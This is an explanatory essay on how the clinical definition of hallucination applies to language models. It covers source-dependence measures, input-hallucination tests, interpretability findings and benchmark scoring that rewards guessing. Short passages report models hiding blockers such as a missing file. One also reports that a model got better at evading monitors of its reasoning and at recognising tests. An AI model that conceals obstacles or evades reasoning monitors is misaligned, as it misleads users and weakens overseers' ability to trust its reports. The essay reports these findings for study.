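Medical scanning allows a stricter definition. Software reconstructs a CT or MRI image from the scanner's measurements, and when there are too few to determine every detail, it fills in the rest based on what such images usually look like. In 2021, Sayantan Bhadra and colleagues defined hallucination in these images by splitting an image into a part that the measurements determine and a part, the null component, that could change without affecting them. If the matrix *H* turns an image *f* into measurements, the null component is (*I* − *H*⁺*H*)*f*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *H*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *H*. Suppose a scanner records only that the total brightness of two neighbouring pixels is 10. The measurement fixes their average at 5, and the null component is each pixel's difference from that average. If the true values are 7 and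 3 and the software shows 9 and 1, the null component should have been 2 and −2 but is 4 and −4. Both images fit the measurement, so the extra contrast can only have come from the software's assumptions. Bhadra and colleagues call false structure of this kind a hallucination. Their definition lets a researcher calculate what appeared "without an appropriate stimulus", but only if the system's measurements follow a known formula and the researcher knows the true image, which in practice usually means using a simulated scan.

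## What could count as a stimulus for a text model

When a recording is silent or a picture is missing, everyone can agree on what is absent. A text model receives only a prompt, and the four positions on the clinical definition differ on whether anything in or behind that prompt could be a stimulus. This matters most for the compromise that counts reports of absent things, because testers can apply it only if they can say what is absent.

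### The three conditions applied to text

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and it names a court case that doesn't exist. Slade and Bentall's first condition for a hallucination is the absence of an appropriate stimulus, so applying it requires deciding what the appropriate stimulus would have been. When someone hears a voice, the appropriate stimulus is somebody speaking. For the court case, it could be a judgment that the lawyer supplied, the lawyer's request, a law report in the training text, or the case itself. Whether the citation meets the condition depends on which of these is chosen.

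The second condition is that the experience has the full force of a real perception. Comparing what the model writes with and without the relevant source would come closer to testing this than asking whether readers find an invented citation as convincing as a real one, which measures the readers. A tester could mix summaries of contracts the model had received with summaries it wrote when the contract was missing, and ask judges to tell them apart. If they couldn't, the invented summaries would have "full force" in a behavioural sense. Most of the specialists Moritz and colleagues surveyed would relax this condition for patients, so there is little reason to impose it on software.

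The third condition, lack of control, has a more useful counterpart. It excludes a composer's deliberate imagery, and in a model it would exclude invention on request, such as a fictional precedent written for a novelist who asked for one. A tester can apply the condition by telling the model to cite only real cases and counting the inventions that remain. But this measures the user's control over the model rather than the model's control over itself, much as a doctor can quieten a patient's voices with medicine without making them voluntary.

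### A supplied document

A supplied document is the most promising candidate. It comes from outside the model, the model receives it at the time of writing, and the tester can take it away. If a sentence in the answer depends on the document, removing the document should make the sentence less probable. The tester therefore gives the model the same sentence twice, once with the source in the prompt and once without it, and calculates:

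log ratio = ln [*P*(sentence | request and source) / *P*(sentence | request alone)]

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens in turn. Real sentences have very small probabilities, so this example uses easier numbers. The source is a hospital discharge letter that records a penicillin allergy and advises rest.

| Sentence in the summary | Without the letter | With the letter | Log ratio |
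|---|---|---|---|
| "The patient is allergic to penicillin." | 0.001 | 0.20 | 5.3 |
| "The patient should rest." | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.05 |

The letter made the first sentence 200 times as probable but hardly changed the probability of the second, which the model would have been about as likely to write for any patient.

The result depends on what the tester puts in the letter's place. If the tester deletes the letter, a well-trained model may reply that it has received no letter. Every sentence about a patient then becomes improbable, and all the ratios go up. Another patient's letter is a fairer comparison, although the tester should try several because the ratio will vary with the letter. The tester also needs access to the model's probabilities, which is easier to get with open models than with commercial ones.

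Researchers in machine translation were the first to study this kind of dependence. In 2018 Katherine Lee and colleagues added a single word to sentences that a system had translated well. They counted a hallucination when the new translation had almost nothing in common with the old one. Liu and colleagues treat this as the original sense of the word in language processing. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) measured the dependence more directly, by estimating what percentage of each translation came from the source sentence rather than from the words the system had already written. A low percentage from the source identified the most severe hallucinations about twice as accurately as earlier methods.

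*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) later used the log ratio to change what a model writes. The method calculates each possible next word's probability with and without the source, divides the first by the second, raises the result to a chosen power, and multiplies the first probability by it. This favours words that the source made more likely. If the two sentences about the patient were single words and the power were 0.5, the allergy's lead over the advice to rest would grow from 10:1 to about 138:1. The method raised one model's scores for factual accuracy in summaries by 14.3%.

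*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each sentence in a source contributed to a statement a model wrote. The software removes different combinations of sentences from the source and records how the probability of the statement changes. The researchers distinguish the sentences that led the model to write the statement from the sentences that would support it.

### Influence is not support

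A document can strongly influence a sentence that it contradicts. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an article reports that TechCorp had revenue of $2.1 billion, "missing analyst expectations of $2.3 billion". The model's summary wrongly says that TechCorp exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion. Without the article, the model would have had no reason to mention TechCorp or that figure, so the sentence would have a very high log ratio.

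The early translation experiments have the same complication. If adding one word to the source produces a completely different translation, the source has influenced the output, but the output doesn't reflect what the source means. Dale and colleagues also found that comparing the meanings of the source and the translation detected hallucinations even better than measuring the source's contribution to the output.

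The reverse can happen too. The discharge letter supports the advice to rest, but the model would have given that advice anyway. Influence and support therefore vary separately:

| | The source supports the sentence | The source doesn't support the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **The source made it much more probable** | The penicillin allergy, copied correctly | TechCorp "exceeded" expectations |
| **The source hardly affected it** | The advice to rest, which the letter also contains | A cough that is common in such patients but absent from the letter |

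The TechCorp sentence is an intrinsic error, which is closer to an illusion, and the invented cough is an extrinsic one. Source-based scores measure only whether the source supports the output, so a tester who wanted to apply the clinical condition would also have to measure how much the source influenced it. Measuring influence would also help in choosing a fix. Making a model depend more heavily on its source, as Shi and colleagues do, should help with the invented cough, but it could do little for the TechCorp sentence because the model already depended on the article and misread it.

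### The prompt and the training data

The whole prompt is a poor candidate for the stimulus because every answer has a prompt, so a language model could never hallucinate. The clinical definition avoids this problem by specifying an "appropriate" stimulus. A request for legal precedents explains why a chatbot named a case, but it gives no information about any case.

The information in a prompt may be false. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that Freedonia "lies on the east coast, above New York" and asks for its capital. A retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast. The user supplied the location, but the name "Freedstadt" does not appear in the prompt, so a tester who took the user's words as the stimulus would count only the name as a hallucination.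 Liu and colleagues count both as false because they let the retrieved document override the question.

The model's own words also become part of its input as it writes. If it invents a town called Freedstadt and later describes the town's mayor, the earlier mention is a kind of stimulus for the later sentence. A tester would have to exclude everything the model has written from the possible stimuli, or inventions that build on earlier ones would not count as hallucinations.

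Training data is a more serious candidate, and some hallucination tests already use it as the standard. Liu and colleagues mention two of them. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander and colleagues, 2025) sorts false statements by their probable relation to the training text:

- The correct fact was in the training text, but the model got it wrong.
- The training text contained the error, and the model repeated it.
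- The training text contained neither, and the model made the statement up.

Only the third type lacks a stimulus. The second would accurately report a stimulus, so a model that repeated a popular myth would not be hallucinating. The other test, HalluLens by Bang and colleagues, includes questions about animals, medicines and businesses that the researchers invented. These questions are no-signal trials for memory, because the training text can't have contained anything about the invented things.

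Developers rarely publish their training data, so testers have to use a substitute such as Wikipedia, which nearly every model has learned from. Measuring a text's influence is even harder, because the tester would need a second model trained without that text, and training one can cost millions of dollars. Liu and colleagues also cite work suggesting that a model can fail on facts that were in its training text if the text didn't emphasize them enough.

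The clinical objection to counting training text as a stimulus is that a stimulus has to be present when the experience occurs. A woman who hears her late father's voice in the kitchen is hallucinating, even though she heard it daily for forty years. Her past experience explains why she hears that voice and not another, but it isn't a stimulus. Training text similarly shapes what a model writes without being present when the model writes it, so errors about that text look more like failures of memory.

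### The world

One candidate is the world outside the model, which is what people usually mean when they say that a chatbot has lost touch with reality. But the outside world cannot be the stimulus for closed-book questions. In Liu and colleagues' Nobel Prize example, the input contains no announcement of the prize, whether the model wrongly names Murakami or correctly names Fosse. In their terms, the view *V*(*W*, *x*) is empty, although the reference world *W* still exists.

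Suppose a model answers 100 such questions and gets 80 right. All 100 answers meet the condition that no appropriate stimulus is present, so the condition can't separate the 80 right answers from the 20 wrong ones. The tester also can't calculate a log ratio, because the prompt contains nothing to remove. The condition has the same problem with people who answer quiz questions from memory. A contestant who names the wrong laureate has misremembered or guessed, but even a contestant who names the right one isn't perceiving the prize.

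Liu and colleagues deal with this by judging the answer against the world, without using a stimulus. This is a good fact-based score, but it does not use the clinical definition. Defenders of the compromise could reply that a false answer reports something absent from the world, such as a Nobel Prize for Murakami, but then "no stimulus" just means "false", and testers could use that word instead.

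The pages a search tool retrieves are supplied documents, so the tester can check whether each claim depends on a page and whether the page supports it. Two models that name the same wrong Nobel laureate may need different diagnoses if only one had the Nobel committee's announcement in its prompt.

### Missing files and tools

A prompt that refers to a missing file creates a no-signal trial for a text model. If a user writes "Summarise the attached lease" and attaches nothing, the appropriate stimulus would clearly have been the lease, and any rent or end date in the reply did not come from one. This is the closest text equivalent of the questions about pictures that nobody attached.

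Anthropic calls these errors "input hallucinations". *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the tests in the company's system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used two sets of 500 prompts. One set asked for work that required tools the model didn't have, such as running code or querying a database. The other referred to absent attachments or contained placeholders that nobody had filled in. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92 honesty rate fewer hallucinations* (2026) gives results for that model and a later one, both of which Anthropic has since replaced. Expressed as errors, they are:

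| | Unavailable tool | Missing context |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 15.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.5% | 8.2% |

Each model did better on one of the two tests, though with 500 prompts a gap of two percentage points could easily be chance. One test checks whether a model describes the contents of a document it never received, such as a lease, and the other checks whether it reports an action it didn't take, such as running a database query. The second error is more like that of Kopelman's patient, who described a job he no longer had.

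Anthropic publishes the share of replies without a hallucination. The article on Opus 4.7 reported this as the hallucination rate and said that leading companies had "input hallucination rates around 90 percent". It then called them similar to OpenAI's rates, which were 5.8% with web browsing and 10.9% without. The comparison would be poor even with the correct rates, because OpenAI counted responses with incorrect information, while Anthropic counted misreports of what was in the prompt.

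A complete missing-file test would need some prompts with the file attached. Otherwise a model that always denied receiving a file would get a perfect score, much like a speech recogniser that never wrote anything.

OpenAI (2026) ran a similar test for its GPT-6 Astra system card but classed it as a test of deception. The model received a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. It failed if its final message didn't acknowledge the problem, even if it answered correctly from memory. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

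The hallucination section of the same card instead covers factual errors. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported such errors, and checked whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the reported one. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, interviewed in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), complained that the card gave hardly any details of its hallucination benchmark and left out even the number of test items.

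OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than their predecessors to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception".

Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore labelled closely related behaviours in ways that a psychiatrist would consider incompatible, since neither hallucination nor confabulation involves an intention to deceive. The useful question for a tester is whether the model had detected that the file was missing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), summarising OpenAI's findings, describes the models as more likely to omit "known obstacles", which suggests that they had. "Hallucination" is the wrong word, even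 as a loose analogy, if a model's written reasoning notes that the lease is missing and its answer describes the lease anyway, but the analogy is much better if the reasoning treats the lease as present.

However, written reasoning is imperfect evidence. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so it might be more likely to admit that a file is missing in a test than in ordinary use.

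### Familiar names and failed checks

Researchers can also look for the cause of an error in the model's internal activity. They often train a second, simpler network to break that activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a particular topic or situation. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method on small models from Google and Meta. They asked the models about sports players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

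Some features were active mainly for known names and others mainly for unknown ones, whatever the category. Strengthening an unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer questions about names it knew, and strengthening a known-name feature made it invent facts about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The researchers had found these features in a version of the model without chat training, so chat training probably taught the model to use a signal it already had.

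*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that favour a refusal to answer are active by default, and a familiar name activates other features that suppress the refusal. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model said that Batkin played chess.

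The same failure can occur without interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. They concluded that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall his papers. Suppressing the known-answer features made the model decline instead.

People make a comparable mistake. In 1992 the psychologists Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter asked people to judge quickly whether they already knew the answer to an arithmetic problem. People who had often seen the same two numbers with a different operation tended to think they knew the answer. They felt they knew it because the question was familiar, much as the model apparently answered about Karpathy because his name was familiar.

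This evidence suggests that many closed-book errors involve a failed check on memory. Such errors resemble patients' confabulations when the right answer is "I don't know" more than clinical hallucinations, because nothing in the mechanism corresponds to perceiving an absent object. However, the models are old and fairly small, and Lindsey and colleagues reported that their tracing method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A check on whether a name is familiar also can't explain why a model gives the wrong year for an event it knows well.

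Errors with a supplied document seem to arise differently. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) examined models that contradicted documents they had just retrieved, and found that the components that store knowledge from training had too much influence on the answer, while the attention heads that copy information from the prompt had too little. Schmack and colleagues similarly inferred that their mice's brains relied too heavily on expectations and too little on the senses. This makes contradicting a supplied document the best candidate for a text error that works like a failure of perception.

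Psychiatry doesn't draw an absolute line between perception and memory either. Telles-Correia and colleagues describe a theory, close to Slade and Bentall's, that hallucinations result from a failure of source monitoring, the ability to tell whether information came from outside or from one's own mind. On this theory, the man who hears a voice in the silent room is attributing his own thought to someone else. A familiarity check differs from source monitoring because it tests whether the model has information about a subject, not where that information came from.

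Handling a missing file correctly requires something like source monitoring, since the model has to distinguish a lease it has received from one it could make up. A model that summarises a missing lease may also have a simpler fault, a tendency to comply with requests. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that less than 0.1% of a model's neurons (its smallest computing units) were enough to predict when it would hallucinate, and that changing their activity altered how readily models went along with requests, including those based on false premises. "Summarise the attached lease" has a false premise when nobody has attached one.

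Researchers could test these explanations by looking for features that distinguish a document included in the prompt from one the prompt only mentions. If the model described a missing lease while those features indicated that the lease was present, the error would resemble a false perception. If the features correctly indicated that the lease was absent, the model would have had the information it needed but not used it.

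## Whether a hallucination must be false, and whether it must be confident

A made-up court case is both false and confidently stated, so it can't show which of these features, if either, makes it a hallucination. ICD-11 requires neither, but fact-based scores count only false statements as hallucinations, and some AI researchers also require them to be stated confidently.

### Hallucinations that match reality

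An experience can be accurate without being a perception. *Folk intuitions about the causal theory of perception* quotes a 1961 example from Paul Grice, in which someone stimulates a man's brain so that he seems to see a clock on a shelf. There is a clock on the shelf, but Grice thought that if the man's impression stayed the same when someone moved or removed the clock, we would be inclined to say that he did not see it. Philosophers call this a veridical (true to the facts) hallucination. The usual classification, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009), allows such cases because it describes hallucination as not seeing an object at all rather than as getting something wrong.

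Grice's explanation was that the clock played no part in producing the impression. David Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, showed that a causal link is not enough for seeing. In one of his cases, a blind man has electrodes in his brain that give him the experience of a particular landscape. A light meter on his head switches them on whenever the scene in front of him is bright enough. By chance, he is facing that landscape in daylight. The scene causes his experience and the experience matches it, but he would have had the same experience in front of a sunlit car park. Lewis therefore requires that different scenes would have produced correspondingly different experiences, because otherwise any match is "a lucky accident".

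Software that summarises medical letters can have the same fault as the light meter. Suppose it writes "The patient is allergic to penicillin" whenever it receives a discharge letter, and this patient happens to be allergic. Deleting the letter would remove the sentence, which suggests that the sentence came from the letter. But the software would write the same sentence if given the letter of a patient without allergies, which would show that the sentence doesn't depend on the letter's contents. A source-based score would miss the fault because this patient's letter supports the sentence.

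Lewis treats the required dependence as a matter of degree, which makes it easier to test. A tester could change the recorded allergy from penicillin to latex, then to none, and report how often the summary changes to match.

Lewis's hardest case is a man whose eyes work normally, but a censor would give him exactly the same experience if the scene changed. Lewis calls this a hallucination, since the man could not have told one scene from another. *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* bases its account of seeing on a different view of causation, in which what matters is the process that produces the experience, not what would have happened otherwise. On that view the man presumably does see. Lewis's standard is more useful for a hospital, because the next patient's letter will be different and the model's output must change with it.

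### True additions to summaries

The light-meter summary matches its source by luck. A summary can also add true information that isn't in its source, and researchers have disagreed about whether that is a fault. Maynez and colleagues argued in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) that hallucinations are acceptable if they are factually correct and improve the summary.

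Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how common such additions were. They checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar details in 800 news summaries by BART, an early language model, first against the articles and then against outside sources.

| | Details | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
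| Not in the article, but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Not in the article, and false or unconfirmed | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misrepresented the article | 55 | 1.9% |

The researchers judged slightly more than half of the added details to be true. The real proportion was probably higher, because they marked a detail as non-factual if they found nothing online to prove or disprove it.

In one example, the article mentions only "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The model had evidently learned who Juncker was, so this is hardly a lucky accident. It is closer to another of Lewis's cases, in which a man hallucinates a scene that he saw long ago. The past scene matches the hallucination and helped to cause it, but it is no longer in front of him. If the article is the only appropriate stimulus, Juncker's correct title fails the clinical condition just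 as an invented title would. A tester who applied the condition strictly would therefore count both useful background knowledge and inventions as hallucinations.

Cao and colleagues also built a classifier to separate true additions from false ones. It compared the probability of each detail with and without the article, and checked whether the detail appeared there. It was 91% accurate at judging whether details were factual, compared with 81% for a simpler method that only looked for matching words. At judging whether the article supported a detail, it was hardly better than word matching (93.1% against 92.9%). An article can make a true detail more likely without stating it, as when the name "Juncker" makes his title more likely. The researchers then used the classifier to train a summariser, penalising false details but not true additions. Its summaries became more factual without copying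 more from the articles.

Some later tests instead penalise correct answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a test of 100 questions with no supporting text. The model should always abstain, so even a correct answer counts as a hallucination, much as a correct answer about a missing picture can count as a mirage. This makes sense for software that must answer only from approved documents, but it would be a strange way to judge a general chatbot on questions such as what the capital of France is.

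### One hundred sentences

Suppose a model writes 100 sentences based on a set of documents, and a tester checks each sentence against both the documents and the facts.

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source supports it | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| The source doesn't support it | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The source-based hallucination rate is 25% and the fact-based rate is 15%. Only ten sentences count as hallucinations on both measures. The five false sentences that the documents support repeat mistakes in those documents.

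The source-based rate is the right measure when readers want to know what a document says. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a witness statement needs to know what the witness said, including anything the witness got wrong. If the model adds a true fact that the witness never mentioned, the lawyer may attribute it to the witness in court. The same standard should apply to translations and meeting minutes.

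The fact-based rate is better when readers will act on the statements. A faithful summary of an out-of-date web page does not help a traveller who asks whether she needs a visa. A hospital may need both rates when summarising medical records, because staff must be able to trace each statement to the record, but a wrong dose is dangerous even if the record contains it.

Improving one rate can worsen the other. If the model corrected the documents' five mistakes, the fact-based rate would fall to 10%, but the source-based rate would rise to 30% because the documents don't support the corrections. If it instead left out its 15 true additions, the source-based rate would fall to about 12% (10 of the remaining 85 sentences), but the fact-based rate would rise to about 18% (15 of 85), even though the model had made no new false statements.

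Neither rate measures the clinical condition exactly. The 25 unsupported sentences probably include some misreadings, and some of the 75 supported ones may resemble the light-meter case.

Experiments can show whether true statements that a model adds to a summary, but that aren't in the source, should count as errors for a particular use. They can't decide whether the word "hallucination" should imply falsity. Researchers could give readers summaries with and without these additions and compare how well they understand the subject and how often they misattribute a fact to the source. They could also check whether models that make more true additions also make more false ones. If so, even harmless additions would be a useful warning sign of false ones.

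### Different reasons for requiring confidence

Philosophers and clinicians have different ideas about how convincing hallucinations are. Dolcini points out that philosophers usually define hallucinations as indistinguishable from perception, but that many patients' hallucinations can be distinguished from it.

Insight is different from low confidence. Nicolai was sure that he saw apparitions and equally sure that they were unreal. The nearest equivalent for a model would be to give a citation and add that the paper doesn't exist. A model that answers "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1987" is more like someone who thinks they may have heard a voice in noise and gives a low confidence rating.

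Laboratory researchers count only confident false alarms, to exclude guesses. Buck and colleagues write that a confident report shows a "deliberate commitment" to having perceived something. Kim and colleagues require an AI error to be confident to count as a hallucination, because readers have no reason to check a confident error.

| | What it requires | Reason for the requirement |
|---|---|---|
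| ICD-11 | No conviction; the person may have insight | None needed |
| MeSH | The person regards the sensations as real | Part of the definition |
| Laboratory tasks | A high confidence rating, or a long wait in mice | To exclude guesses |
| Kim and colleagues | No expression of doubt in the answer | Readers get no warning |

Kim and colleagues' rule concerns the reader, unlike the laboratory rule, which concerns the person who makes the report. Under their rule, a response is confident if it doesn't explicitly express uncertainty, so a model can count as confident even when it gave its answer a low probability.

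A model can also be wrong while its internal confidence is high. *CalibraRL* (2026), which studies models that answer from retrieved documents, reports many wrong answers with confidence above 0.8. Accuracy rose with confidence but was generally lower, and the average gap was about 32 percentage points. Training that rewards only correct answers does not distinguish hesitant errors from confident ones.

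### Why tests reward guessing

Some confident errors may start as guesses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in two stages why these errors persist, starting with a statistical cause. A model can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from general patterns. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training, even if the text contains no errors.

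Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Developers choose and adjust models partly by these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model about a penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold that the tester chooses. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

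*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering pays when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, or *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*. The two *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only if it is more than *t* confident. Here is how the penalty affects a model that is 80% sure:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering |
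|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule in which a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. It notes that this gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

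*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), from the same team, tested the idea on two older OpenAI models, using the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA test. The last row of this table applies a penalty of 1 to the models' results.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
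| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would earn credit and they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini moved slightly ahead, with 21.8% accuracy against 20.2%. Apparently o4-mini had led only because it guessed more.

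They also tested four larger models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with stated penalties. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have scored higher.

On this account, many AI hallucinations are the kind of error that the laboratory researchers try to exclude. A person who reports hearing a voice because answering "yes" might earn a reward isn't necessarily hallucinating, but Kalai and colleagues treat a model that names a birthday because guessing earns points as a standard case of hallucination. The laboratory researchers use confidence to exclude guesses, whereas Kalai and colleagues use it to describe guesses that don't look like guesses.

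### Benchmarks with penalties

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing factual errors.

Some newer tests deduct points for wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues cited the argument when they introduced AA-Omniscience, whose net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer and so makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts four points for each wrong answer from systems that retrieve documents, which raises the threshold to 80%. It doesn't tell the systems about the penalty, because it measures how they behave as sold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the penalty unstated has an advantage, since users rarely state a confidence threshold. But a system can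 then lose points for taking a risk that some customers would have wanted.

The older tests have changed less. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), four widely used benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, programming and arithmetic still gave no reward for abstaining in September 2026. The incentive to guess is stronger when developers also train models on such a test's questions, because the scoring rule then shapes the model directly.

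Stating the penalty may not be enough either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen or stayed the same. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct, so they had mostly reacted to being offered the option to abstain.

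The models in Moon's main experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, and the larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. Still, a lower hallucination rate on a test with penalties doesn't by itself show that a model takes its chance of being wrong into account. The tester also needs to check that the model abstains more as the penalty rises, and that it never answers a question at one threshold that it declined at a lower one.

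### Errors that come with a warning

Whether a test should count an error that the model flagged as doubtful depends on how informative the flag is. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 20 wrong. Model C flags 30 answers as doubtful, 15 of which are wrong. Model D flags all 100. If flagged errors don't count, model C has five hallucinations and model D has none, even though model D's flags don't help a reader identify the wrong answers. Model C's flags do, because half of its flagged answers are wrong, compared with 7% of the rest (5 of 70).

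A tester should therefore report flagged and unflagged errors separately, along with how many right answers the model flagged (15 of 80 for model C and all 80 for model D). A calibration score, which measures how well stated confidence matches accuracy, can't replace these counts. Kalai and colleagues imagine a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, yet they say that it hallucinates 100% of the time, and that it would often be better to withhold such answers, especially from users who ignore warnings. This fits poorly with their own description of hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods", and suggests that even researchers who state the confidence requirement don't always apply it.

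Two experiments would help decide the matter for a given use. In the first, researchers would show people wrong answers with and without an expression of doubt and record how often people checked the answers. If people ignored the doubt, a test meant to predict harm should count errors expressed with doubt as fully as other errors. In the second, researchers would ask a model the same questions several times, changing only the stated penalty for a wrong answer. An error that disappears as the penalty rises was probably a guess, provided the model keeps giving its well-supported answers. An error that remains at a penalty of 9 could reflect misplaced certainty or a model that doesn't adjust to penalties. Moon's method of supplying the probability directly can help tell these apart, because a model that still answers when told its answer is probably wrong isn't using the penalty.
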